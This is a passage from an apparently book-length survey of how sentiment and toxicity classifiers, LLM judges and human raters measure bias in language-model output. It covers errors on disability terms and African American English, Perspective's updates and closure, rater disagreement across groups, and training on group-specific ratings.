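Venkit and Wilson (2021), in *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis*, tested whether words for disability affect scores in the same way. They took 141 sentences about disability from Twitter and replaced "disability" or "disabled" with terms of four kinds:

- clinical terms, such as "depression" and "hearing loss"
- everyday terms, such as "autistic", "deaf" and "mentally handicapped"
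- terms for people without disabilities, such as "neurotypical"
- ordinary adjectives, such as "tall" and "muscular"

The rest of each sentence stayed the same, so any difference in the average scores comes from the terms. The table below includes TextBlob, a simple sentiment tool that looks up words in a list, as VADER does. DistilBERT is a small neural network trained to classify sentiment.

| Tool | Clinical | Everyday | Not disabled | Ordinary adjectives |
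|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER, sentiment | −0.21 | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| TextBlob, sentiment | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| DistilBERT, sentiment | −0.64 | −0.62 | −0.49 | −0.47 |
| Detoxify, toxicity | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Detoxify (unbiased), toxicity | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

VADER penalized the clinical terms most, probably because it counts words like "depression" and "loss" as negative wherever they occur. The clinical terms hardly raised the toxicity classifiers' scores, but the everyday ones scored three to four times as high as ordinary adjectives. "Autistic" and "mentally handicapped" had the highest scores. Many people now consider "handicapped" offensive, so part of that increase may be fair. That reasoning doesn't apply to "autistic", which many autistic people call themselves.

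Venkit and Wilson also wrote their own sentences with a slot for the term. "My ___ neighbour has a butterfly garden" had an average VADER score of −0.31 with clinical terms in the slot, compared with 0.03 with ordinary adjectives. DistilBERT gave "I am a ___ student" an average of −0.995 with clinical terms, almost the lowest score possible, and 0.61 with ordinary adjectives.

A community model that repeats such a term from its prompt will therefore score lower on sentiment, whatever else it writes. If researchers used VADER to compare replies about people with depression and replies about tall people, they could expect a gap of a few tenths even from an unbiased model. That gap is as large as many of those between groups in Wald and Pfahler's experiment.

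### African American English

Toxicity classifiers also make mistakes that depend on who wrote the text. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that features of African American English were correlated with toxic labels in several large hate speech datasets. Classifiers trained on these datasets learned to treat the dialect itself as a sign of abuse.

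Some of Andrade and colleagues' examples express the same thought in standard English and in African American English. Rewriting "I can't forget you" as "Cant fuhgit you" raised its toxicity score from 0.04 to 0.24 with Perspective, from 0.03 to 0.76 with Detoxify and from 0.02 to 0.53 with Detoxify's unbiased version. The sentence contains no insult, swear word or group name. VADER scored neither spelling as negative, presumably because its lexicon contains none of the words.

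In a larger test, reported in *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard English. Wald and Pfahler scored their replies with the same Detoxify model.

| Average score | African American English | Standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.279 | 0.148 |
| Obscenity | 0.186 | 0.077 |
| Insult | 0.117 | 0.043 |
| Identity hate | 0.046 | 0.005 |

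The average toxicity score was almost twice as high for tweets in African American English, and the identity hate score was nearly nine times as high. But the median toxicity score for the dialect was only about 0.05, so a minority of tweets with high scores raised the average.

Ghimire attributes the difference to the classifier and treats all 20,000 tweets as harmless, but nobody had labeled them for abuse. Some were surely abusive, and the two sets may have contained different amounts of abuse or swearing. The obscenity scores suggest that swearing differed, although the classifier may have made the same mistake in those scores. The dialect labels also came from a statistical model rather than a linguist. The result shows that toxic-bert gives tweets in the dialect higher scores, but not how much of the difference is error.

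Andrade and colleagues counted expressions from a dictionary of African American English in tweets, subtitles of YouTube film reviews and transcripts of interviews, then adjusted statistically for swear words, informal language and grammar. In all three kinds of text, those with more of these expressions still received higher Perspective scores. Each version of Detoxify showed the same pattern in two of the three.

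They also looked for pairs of sentences with similar meanings but very different scores, one among the most toxic or negative 2.5% and the other among the least. In the interviews, the worse-scoring sentence contained more of the dictionary's expressions in 77% of 243 pairs and fewer in 12%. In the film reviews, it contained more in 48% of 568 pairs and fewer in 37%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the dictionary doesn't separate the dialects well. The interviews came from one collection of African American speakers and another of white speakers from Ohio. Andrade and colleagues counted about 0.96 of its expressions per sentence in both groups, so the dictionary must include many expressions common to both. Longer sentences tend to contain more of these expressions and more words that can raise a toxicity score, which may account for some of the pairs. The rewritten sentences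 are more convincing, but there are only a few.

For community models, this error mainly distorts comparisons between forums. If many members of one forum write in African American English, the model trained on their posts will too, and it will seem more toxic even if it is no more hostile to anyone. The error affects the gap between groups only if the model uses the dialect more when it writes about some groups than about others. That could easily happen with prompts about Black people.

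### Classifiers trained on partisan text

Someone who studies a forum with its own slang may want to train the classifier on the forum's posts first, so that it can interpret them. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this can change how well the classifier detects hate against different groups. The researchers used a hate speech classifier to remove potentially hateful text from four sources: left-leaning news outlets, right-leaning news outlets, left-leaning Reddit forums and right-leaning Reddit forums. They then continued RoBERTa's pretraining on each source separately, fine-tuned the four resulting models on the same labeled examples of hate speech, and tested how well each detected hate against ten groups. Higher scores mean better detection.

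| Target of the hate | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.93 | 89.84 | 88.81 | 88.03 |
| Muslims | 89.98 | 89.90 | 88.68 | 89.26 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.19 | 89.96 | 88.91 | 88.43 |
| Jewish people | 89.85 | 89.50 | 89.74 | 89.00 |
| Asian people | 91.55 | 90.66 | 90.62 | 89.72 |
| Latino people | 91.28 | 91.15 | 89.97 | 89.31 |
| Women | 86.81 | 87.42 | 86.44 | 86.03 |
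| Christians | 87.82 | 87.65 | 89.62 | 87.65 |
| Men | 85.63 | 86.20 | 86.93 | 83.69 |
| White people | 86.22 | 85.13 | 86.35 | 86.86 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate against minorities and right-leaning models at detecting hate against dominant groups such as men and white people. The results support the first claim well, as both left-leaning models beat both right-leaning ones for Black, Muslim, LGBTQ+, Asian and Latino people, and for women. The second claim holds only for white people. The model trained on right-leaning Reddit forums had the lowest score of any model for hate against men, and it tied with the left-leaning Reddit model for hate against Christians.

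The differences between models are also small, mostly one or two points. All four models detected hate against Black people better than hate against white people, by 1.2 to 4.7 points. The right-leaning Reddit model had the smallest gap, mainly because it was the worst of the four at detecting hate against Black people.

In one example, both right-leaning models missed a post that condemned "race mixing with asians", which the left-leaning models caught. In another, the right-leaning models caught a joke about child abuse by priests that was labeled as hate against Christians, but the left-leaning models missed it.

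Some of the variation between groups may be chance. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, trained toxicity classifiers repeatedly with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the order of the examples and some of the starting weights. They compared errors on posts that mentioned religion with errors on posts that did not, using a measure called equalized odds:

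equalized odds gap = the larger of |t₁ − t₂| and |f₁ − f₂|

Here t is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags, f is the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake, and the numbers stand for the two sets of posts. Across the runs of one large model, this gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.30, while accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. A developer who picks the most accurate run could therefore get almost any amount of bias in that range.

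Baldini and colleagues also found that adjusting a classifier's scores after training is a partial remedy that takes little computation. For one classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments, the adjustment reduced the gap from 0.20 to 0.11 for comments mentioning Muslims and from 0.10 to 0.03 for those mentioning Christians, but the gap stayed at 0.15 for comments mentioning LGBT people.

### How errors create or hide a gap

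In an example from Ghimire, the classifier toxic-bert scored "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" at 0.68 and the same sentence about a "Muslim guy" at 0.90. Both sentences describe the same crime, so the difference of 0.22 is an error. If a language model wrote only these two sentences, one for each religion, its average toxicity would differ by 0.22 between the religions even though it treated both men the same way.

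Many studies count the texts that score above a cutoff instead of averaging scores, which can make the error larger or smaller. With a cutoff of 0.70, the classifier flags only the sentence about the Muslim, so the gap is 100 percentage points. The gap disappears with a cutoff of 0.65, because the classifier flags both sentences, and with a cutoff of 0.95, because it flags neither.

The same thing happens with thousands of replies. Let h be the share of replies about a group that are really hostile. As before, t is the share of hostile replies that the classifier flags, and f is the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Then

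share flagged = h × t + (1 − h) × f

The following numbers are invented, but the differences in error rates are plausible. Before Baldini and colleagues adjusted a Jigsaw-trained classifier, one of its two error rates differed by 20 percentage points between comments that mentioned Muslims and comments that didn't.

| Replies about | Really hostile (h) | Hostile ones flagged (t) | Harmless ones flagged (f) | Share flagged |
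|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Model A:* Christians | 10% | 80% | 5% | 12.5% |
| *Model A:* Muslims | 10% | 80% | 20% | 26% |
| *Model B:* Christians | 10% | 80% | 5% | 12.5% |
| *Model B:* Muslims | 20% | 40% | 5% | 12% |

Model A is equally hostile to Muslims and Christians, but the classifier often flags harmless replies that mention Muslims, which creates a gap of 13.5 points. Model B is twice as hostile to Muslims as to Christians, but the classifier misses much of that hostility because the language is calm, so the model seems almost perfectly fair. The Ummah model's calm reply about stoning is an example of the kind of hostility the classifier misses.

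Comparing a model with its own base model removes part of the problem, because the false alarms occur in both measurements. Suppose fine-tuning makes Model A more hostile to both groups, so that h rises from 10% to 20% for each. The share flagged rises by 10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5 points for Christians and by 10 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 6 points for Muslims. The measured gap shrinks from 13.5 to 12 points even though hostility rose equally for both groups. This 1.5-point error is much smaller than the original 13.5 points, but it could still lead someone to report that fine-tuning had reduced the bias.

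This also assumes that t and f stay the same after fine-tuning. They may not, because a model fine-tuned on a forum picks up slang, swearing and perhaps dialect, and the classifier's mistakes depend on all three.

If people have labeled enough replies about each group to estimate t and f, one can work backward to the real share of hostile replies:

h = (share flagged − f) / (t − f)

For Model A's replies about Muslims, this gives (26 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 10%, which is correct. The same calculation would give 28% with the error rates for Christians, so each group needs its own labels.

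### Perspective changes and closes

The error rates discussed so far apply to a classifier that stays the same, but Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly, and users could not keep an earlier version. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw announced changes in an online group but said that it could not cover every update there.

Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect in 2023 by rescoring the sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts with a newer version of the tool. The number of prompts rated toxic fell by 49%, from roughly 20,000 to 10,000, even though 232 prompts were newly rated toxic. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models in the toxicity test of HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks, so one model could rank above another only because it was tested later.

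Updating Perspective is reasonable, since new slurs and coded insults keep appearing. But anyone who compares scores from different years may mistake the effect of an update for a difference between the models. An update can also change the gap in scores between two groups, and outsiders would have no way to tell whether the model or Perspective had changed.

Hartmann and colleagues' review of 241 papers shows how much research is affected. Of these, 18 were critiques of Perspective. The rest used it as follows:

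| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a system to compare other classifiers with | 83 |
| To evaluate the output of language models | 61 |
| To study online discussions | 50 |
| To filter training text | 29 |

A test is circular if the same tool filters a model's training text and scores the finished model. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering reduces a model's coverage of African American English, so the model is likely to write the dialect less often. When the developer then scores the model with Perspective, the tool has less of the dialect to flag by mistake. The model's score improves partly because of the filter's errors, and the test doesn't show what the filter removed.

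Researchers also trained new classifiers on Perspective's scores and then judged them by how well they agreed with Perspective. A classifier that copied Perspective's errors would have done better on this test than one that corrected them.

Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, so abuse at the end of a long reply doesn't affect the score. Its published definition describes a toxic comment as both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, but the instructions for the people who labeled the training comments required only one of the two.

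Perspective will close at the end of 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues' archive of Perspective scores covers 77 datasets. It contains scores and record numbers but not the texts, so users have to get the texts from the original datasets, where some posts may no longer exist. Researchers can use the archive to check how closely a new classifier agrees with Perspective on old text, but not to score the output of a new model.

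### What the replacements fix

Detoxify avoids silent updates because anyone can download a particular version and keep it. It still has most of the other problems, including Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and the errors described above. According to its documentation, it tends to rate swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but the name usually used to call it refers to the latest model, so the model behind it can change, as Perspective's did. Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are downloadable language models trained to check text against a written policy. Users can put a definition of abuse in the prompt and adapt it to the forum. This makes the definition explicit, but two researchers who use different prompts are measuring different things. Hartmann and colleagues find no available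 classifier that is reproducible and has a clear definition of what it measures.

An LLM judge is more flexible still, because researchers can ask it whether a reply insults the group in question or someone else. It can also detect hostility in polite language. In the experiment with racist training examples, GPT-4o found stereotypes in replies that Detoxify gave low scores.

How well LLM judges detect toxicity depends heavily on the model. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested several tools on posts about video games, mostly romance games aimed at women. Two experienced players of such games had labeled the posts by hand. The table gives the results for 2,053 Reddit posts, of which about 4.5% were toxic. Precision is the share of flagged posts that were toxic, recall is the share of toxic posts that the tool flagged, and F1 combines the two. All four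 language models received the same kind of prompt, with five examples.

| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.08 |

GPT-4o mini was far better than Perspective, but its larger sibling GPT-4o missed nine out of ten toxic posts. On posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, DeepSeek-V3 came first with an F1 of 0.82. A researcher can't assume that a more capable model is a better judge and has to check it against human labels from the same forum. (There were only about 90 toxic posts in the Reddit set, but that is enough to tell 10% from 78%.)

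Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, found a smaller advantage for language models over ordinary classifiers. Perspective was right on 50% of 982 texts labeled by trained students, even with a cutoff chosen on a separate sample of the same data. The main language models they tried were right on 73% to 77% without instructions to reason. RoBERTa and BERT, both fine-tuned on the students' other labels, reached 79%. Models designed to reason before answering did no better. For a project with thousands of labeled examples, a small trained classifier may work as well as an LLM judge, and the project can keep the classifier unchanged.

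Atil and colleagues also broke the results down by the group each text was about, which matters most for measuring bias. Accuracy ranged from 41% to 100%, and no model did equally well for all groups. Many groups had few texts, with 37 about disability and nine about men, so the extremes are partly chance. There were also only 41 texts about Muslims, 49 about Jewish people and 64 about Black people, too few to rule out a ten-point difference in accuracy between any two of these groups. These results therefore don't show that LLM judges are free of the group bias found in older classifiers.

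A judge may also give a different answer when it scores the same text again. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on tasks that included recognizing toxic statements about minority groups. They repeated each request, added a meaningless string of characters to the instructions, or changed the order of two arguments. On average, 2% to 9% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. Verdicts changed much more often when the researchers argued with the judges, but this doesn't happen in an ordinary scoring run.

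The tests deliberately used borderline texts, so verdicts would probably change less often on typical output. If the changes are random, they also have little effect on an average over thousands of replies, because most cancel out. In a small test with 50 replies per group, however, a change in 9% of verdicts would affect four or five replies, and if most changed in the same direction, the group's rate would shift by several percentage points.

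Disagreement among the nine models was the best predictor of which verdicts would change under pressure, better than asking one model repeatedly. *Jagged Judges* doesn't report whether verdicts are less stable for text about some groups than about others. A stable judge may still be inaccurate, because it can repeat the same biased verdict every time.

### Regard instead of sentiment

A better classifier doesn't help much if it measures the wrong thing. Sheng, Chang and colleagues proposed regard, the measure used in the OpinionGPT experiment, in 2019 as an alternative to sentiment. A regard classifier labels a text as positive, neutral or negative according to how it makes the person or group in it look. These invented sentences show how the two measures can differ:

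| Sentence | Sentiment of the wording | Regard |
|---|---|---|
| Her patients cried when the nurse died. | Negative | Positive |
| He was happy and proud of the money he stole. | Positive | Negative |
| The nurse had a horrible week. | Negative | Neutral |
| He is a kind and honest neighbor. | Positive | Positive |

In principle, regard solves several of the problems in Wald and Pfahler's experiment. A reply that insults the person asking about asexual people should not count against asexual people. A sad reply about homelessness should count as neutral if it doesn't blame the homeless. Even a calm sentence about executing people for being gay should count as negative, since it presents them as deserving death.

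Other cases are harder to judge. Replies that show poor people only as victims may be sympathetic but are hardly an equal portrayal. The Cryptocurrency model's compliments about girls' looks would probably also count as positive regard, because a score for a single text can't measure how often a model brings up looks.

Measuring regard also requires a classifier trained on labeled text, which can make the same kinds of mistakes with identity terms and dialect. Such a mistake could account for the OpinionGPT adapters' more negative portrayals of Black people. A simple check is to score sentences that differ only in the group's name, as Venkit and Wilson did for sentiment. Any difference in regard would then be the classifier's error.

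One can also replace the name with a neutral placeholder such as "XYZ" before scoring, so that the name itself doesn't affect the score. This works for both sentiment and toxicity classifiers, but it doesn't hide other clues, such as a mention of a mosque, and it removes information that the classifier may need. For example, "XYZ should go back to their own country" is hostile if "XYZ" replaces "immigrants", but it might be harmless if it replaces "tourists".

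Regard therefore suits the study of unequal portrayal better than sentiment does, but a particular classifier may not measure it accurately. To test this, researchers would need to have people rate the portrayal in several hundred forum-style replies about each group, then check whether the regard classifier agrees with those ratings more closely than VADER does. They would have to check each group separately, because a classifier can agree well with people on average and still make most of its errors on one group.

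## How judgments differ between groups of people

People often disagree when they rate posts, which makes it harder to check a classifier against their ratings. HateXplain is a collection of posts that raters labeled as hateful, offensive or normal. According to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), raters disagreed about 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts in HateXplain. In the test set, they disagreed about 68% of the posts with the final label "offensive" and 36% of those with the label "normal". For 43% of the disputed test posts, every rater chose either "hateful" or "offensive", so they disagreed only about how bad the post was.

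Some of this disagreement is carelessness or chance, but some of it depends on who the raters are.

### Beliefs and politics

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people in the United States rate 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, such as "Where is white history month?" Five were in African American English, and five contained swear words but insulted no group. The raters also answered questions about their politics and beliefs. The table shows how strongly some of these traits correlated with the ratings.

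| Rater's trait | Prejudiced posts, rated racist | African American English, rated racist | Swearing, rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | none |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | none | 0.25 |

A correlation of −0.57 means that scores on the racist beliefs scale account for about a third (0.57²) of the variation in how racist people found the prejudiced posts. Part of this relationship is almost true by definition, because the scale measures, among other things, whether people deny racial inequality. One of the posts claims that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", and people who agree are unlikely to call the post racist.

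Conservatives were more tolerant of the prejudiced posts and less tolerant of swearing, so neither side is simply more sensitive. If one community model swears constantly and another expresses prejudice politely, which one looks worse could depend on the raters' politics.

Raters' race made less difference to their ratings than their beliefs did. On average, Black raters scored the prejudiced posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, compared with 3.59 for white raters. The two groups' ratings of the posts in African American English did not differ significantly.

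In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Some of these posts contained swear words or reclaimed slurs, which may explain why the effect was clearer than in the first study.

### Raters from the group under discussion

For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues recruited three pools of US raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments, two-thirds of them chosen because they mentioned Black or LGBTQ people.

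On average, the pools' toxicity ratings hardly differed. A control rater's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.96 times those of an LGBTQ rater and 0.99 times those of an African American rater, and the second difference was not significant. The largest difference was over threats. A control rater's odds of seeing a threat in a comment were 0.71 times those of an African American rater, so if 10% of African American raters saw one, about 7% of control raters would.

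The pools differed much more on particular comments. On a scale from −2 (very toxic) to 1 (not toxic), the African American pool's average was at least one point away from the control pool's for 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ pool's was for 12.5%. One comment sarcastically predicted that because a man who had shot two police officers was white, people would call him mentally ill rather than a terrorist. All five control raters found it toxic, and none of the African American raters did. Another comment mentioned, as if in passing, that a killer was Black and the victims were white. All five African American raters found that toxic, but no control rater did.

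These examples come from the 100 comments with the widest disagreement. Two random sets of five people would also differ by a full point on some comments, so identity can't account for all of the 12%.

When the pools disagreed widely, the control raters more often called the comment toxic. In the social media posts that Suvarna and colleagues studied, outsiders similarly gave higher toxicity ratings than group members to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to content about Asian people.

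Using outsiders' ratings can distort the measured gap in toxicity between groups as well as its level. For example, if Black raters found a model's replies about Black people as toxic as Asian raters found its replies about Asian people, outsiders would probably still rate the replies about Black people as more toxic. This would create a gap that is absent from the groups' own ratings.

### Experts, crowds and countries

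Most datasets have three to five ratings per text, too few to compare groups on a single text. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They discarded 19 careless raters, leaving 104. They counted a conversation as unsafe for a rater who answered yes to any of 16 questions, which covered misinformation and political bias as well as hate.

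A safety expert had also labeled each conversation, and other experts had checked the label. The checked label differed from the raters' majority verdict in 34% of conversations. In 30%, the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", and in 4% the reverse was true. Replacing the expert labels with a majority vote would thus lower the share of the same chatbot conversations labeled unsafe by 26 percentage points.

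A second DICES set has 990 conversations and 173 raters from the United States and India, but Aroyo and colleagues mainly analyze the American set. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, lists larger international collections, including one on offensive language with raters from 21 countries.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) directly compared toxicity ratings from the United States and Germany. The study had 1,095 people, about half in each country, rate an uncensored model's replies to prompts about gender, in English or in German translation. Country, politics and ethnicity made no significant difference to the toxicity ratings, but gender did. A man's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 0.82 times a woman's, which Ali and colleagues describe as rating replies "18% less toxic".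 At that odds ratio, if 50% of women called a reply toxic, about 45% of men would.

People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.38 among women and among men, 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among white raters and 0.44 among Black raters. A rater's group is therefore a weak predictor of how that rater will judge a particular reply.

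People who share a language and culture can still disagree. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic speakers rated language models' answers from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness, not toxicity. Each of the 50 most disputed answers received both a 1 and a 5. For example, an answer about whether a man can marry two women at the same time received two 1s and a 5. Extreme ratings are likely among answers chosen for being disputed, but the raters' written reasons are more informative, because in almost every case both sides explained their ratings coherently and applied different criteria.

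### How an average removes a minority view

Imagine that ten people rate three texts about a minority group. Three of the raters belong to the group and seven do not.

| Text | Members who find it toxic | Others who find it toxic | Average | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke with a reclaimed slur | 0 of 3 | 6 of 7 | 0.6 | Toxic |
| Coded insult | 3 of 3 | 1 of 7 | 0.4 | Not toxic |
| Clumsy compliment | 1 of 3 | 3 of 7 | 0.4 | Not toxic |

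Every member of the group considers the joke non-toxic and the insult toxic, but the majority labels are the reverse. A classifier trained on these labels would learn to flag the group's own humor and ignore an insult that all its members recognize.

Averages keep more information than majority labels, but they still give the coded insult and the clumsy compliment the same score. To tell the two texts apart, a researcher needs to know how each rater scored them and which raters belong to the group.

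Three members out of ten is also a high estimate for a small group. If a group makes up 5% of the available raters, the chance that ten random raters include none of its members is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. When that happens, the data contain no judgments from that group.

### Training on one group's feedback

Ali and colleagues also used their ratings to fine-tune seven uncensored models with between 1 and 14 billion weights. They used direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. For each reply, let s be the logarithm of its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. Training then lowers

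−log σ(s_preferred − s_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Before training, both values of s are 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Raters with different standards prefer different replies, so training on their preferences changes the model in different ways.

GPT-4o mini scored the trained models' replies for toxicity from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. If every reply scored either 0 or 1, that would mean 3.5 fewer toxic replies in every 100. Someone chatting with both models probably wouldn't notice the difference, but it could add up on a service that generates millions of replies. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings had an effect about seven times as large, lowering the score by 0.242.

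The comparisons by politics and ethnicity concerned emotional awareness, meaning how well a reply recognizes and considers the user's feelings. GPT-4o mini scored each reply 0 or 1 on this measure. Models trained on liberals' ratings averaged 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white people's ratings averaged 0.046 higher than those trained on Black people's. Each difference amounts to about five more emotionally aware replies per 100. The models did not differ significantly in toxicity, but they were trained on ratings of emotional awareness, so this result does not show how training on liberals' or Black people's toxicity ratings would affect toxicity.

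In all three comparisons, the model trained on ratings from the group that had judged the original replies more harshly scored better. Women had rated the replies as more toxic than men did, and liberals and white people had rated them as less emotionally aware than conservatives and Black people did, respectively. Harsh ratings may give a model more to correct. The scores also depend on how GPT-4o mini judges replies, so a model that had learned men's preferences perfectly would lose points wherever those preferences differed from GPT-4o mini's judgments.

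The way Ali and colleagues combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Most common rating for each reply | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each reply | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

The researchers conclude that disagreement is useful information and that majority voting discards it. The result for averages partly supports this, since averaging and majority voting use the same replies. But each reply had only about three raters, who chose among five options. Three people can easily give three different ratings, and the researchers broke ties at random. This probably explains why the most common rating did little better than a single person's. With more raters or fewer options, majority voting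 might lose less information.

Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers rather than text generators on each pool's ratings. The classifier trained on the control pool's ratings gave a toxicity score of 0.52 to a comment that supported LGBT people and rejected the idea that gay marriage is a sin, while the one trained on LGBTQ raters' scores gave it 0.12. The classifier trained on African American raters' scores was worse than the control at separating harmless comments containing "gay" or "queer" from toxic ones, which suggests that one minority group's ratings cannot replace another's.

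### Predicting a group's ratings with a language model

If members of a group are hard to recruit, a researcher might ask a language model what they would say. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Fallback to Frontline* with 120 online comments. At least 50 people from a group had rated each comment for themselves. The models estimated, for example, what percentage of women would find the comment toxic. A single estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings, and more accurate than one person's guess about the group, even when that person belonged to it.

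This is less impressive than it sounds, because three to five ratings are not very accurate. If a share p of women find a comment toxic, the average of k women's yes-or-no answers has a typical error of

√(p(1 − p) / k)

If 40% of women find a comment toxic, an estimate of that share has a standard error of 28 percentage points with three raters and 22 with five. The model's advantage disappears once a researcher can afford more raters.

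The models' estimates were also worse where they would be most useful. In tests on the DICES ratings, errors grew as the group became more specific, for instance from women to Black women with a college degree, and were generally larger for smaller racial groups. Studies of bias depend on differences in how groups rate the same comment. Amin and colleagues tested how well the models estimated these differences between men and non-binary people, and human guessers beat most of the models.

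Letting a model reason before answering often made its estimates worse. Amin and colleagues found that the models shifted from estimating what people would say to applying their own rule for what counts as toxic.

### Adjusting to the individual user

Another approach is to give each user a separate standard. Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, compared seven ways to do this with Llama 3.1 8B without further training. They used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot replies from 0 to 100. For each person, they calculated a sensitivity to each of six kinds of toxicity:

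sensitivity = sum of (dislike × toxicity score) / sum of dislike, where dislike = 1 − rating / 100

Perspective provided the toxicity scores. A method succeeded if its replies had scores closer to those of the reply the person had liked best. All seven methods reduced the gap between these scores, by 28% to 47%.

Much of this improvement was not specific to individual users, though. The most successful method added a safety instruction and a few examples to the prompt, which made replies milder in general. For this method and two others, the improvements were hardly more concentrated on each user's particular sensitivities than expected by chance. A method that rewrote the user's prompt moved replies further from the preferred ones for mixed-race users, although differences in group size make such comparisons uncertain.

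The sensitivity formula is also a poor measure of sensitivity. Suppose two people rate every reply 50. Their dislike is always 0.5 and cancels out, so each person's "sensitivity" is the average toxicity of the replies they saw. The person who asked about more heated subjects would appear more sensitive. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles may partly reflect exposure and Perspective's own biases.

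Another problem is that personal settings could make a model's portrayal of a group depend on who is asking. When asked whether Islam is a peaceful religion, the unadjusted model emphasized conquest and violence. For a user with a high sensitivity to attacks on identity, one of the methods steered the answer toward compassion and tolerance. A user with a low sensitivity score might still get the original answer.

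### Whose standard should count

Developers who release one model to everybody have a good reason to want one shared standard. Without it, nobody can fairly compare two models, and a hostile forum could declare its own hostility acceptable. The usual objection is that a shared standard still comes from particular people. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17). The difference is only suggestive, since it just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). A shared standard can at least be made explicit so that people can debate it.

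The case for separate community standards is that the same words can mean different things to different groups. Friends who insult each other for fun, or who use a reclaimed slur, understand the words differently from a stranger, and they tend to be penalized for it under a shared standard. But a model fine-tuned on a community's posts often describes people outside that community. If a forum despises Muslims, its members may well find their model's replies about Muslims reasonable. A community's own standard is therefore suitable for judging banter among its members, but much less so for judging what they write about outsiders.

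Goyal and colleagues favor asking the people targeted, because they bear the harm and may recognize insults that outsiders miss. This seems the best of the three standards for measuring unequal portrayal, since the question is whether the text demeans those people. However, it does not produce a single verdict, because members of a group disagree and many texts concern several groups at once. It also requires people to read abuse about themselves. Goyal and colleagues limited this exposure by drawing only 30% of their comments from those that Perspective scored above 0.6.

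Language models could reduce that burden by estimating a group's ratings, but Amin and colleagues point out that accuracy isn't the only consideration. When the stakes are high, the people affected may deserve to be asked, even if a model could predict their average answer.

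## Case reports of released chatbots trained on user posts

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the prompts, and few other people read the output. Chatbots trained on people's messages, or connected to a social media platform, have also produced abuse in public. These incidents had no experimental controls, so it is hard to tell what caused the abuse.

A chatbot's reply depends on more than its training. Its model picks the words according to a probability of the form

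P(reply | instructions, live text, conversation; weights)

In the instructions, usually called a system prompt, the company tells the model how to behave. The live text is anything the software fetches while answering, such as search results or other posts in a thread. The conversation is what the user has typed. Fine-tuning on posts changes the weights, while a user who goads the chatbot changes only the conversation.

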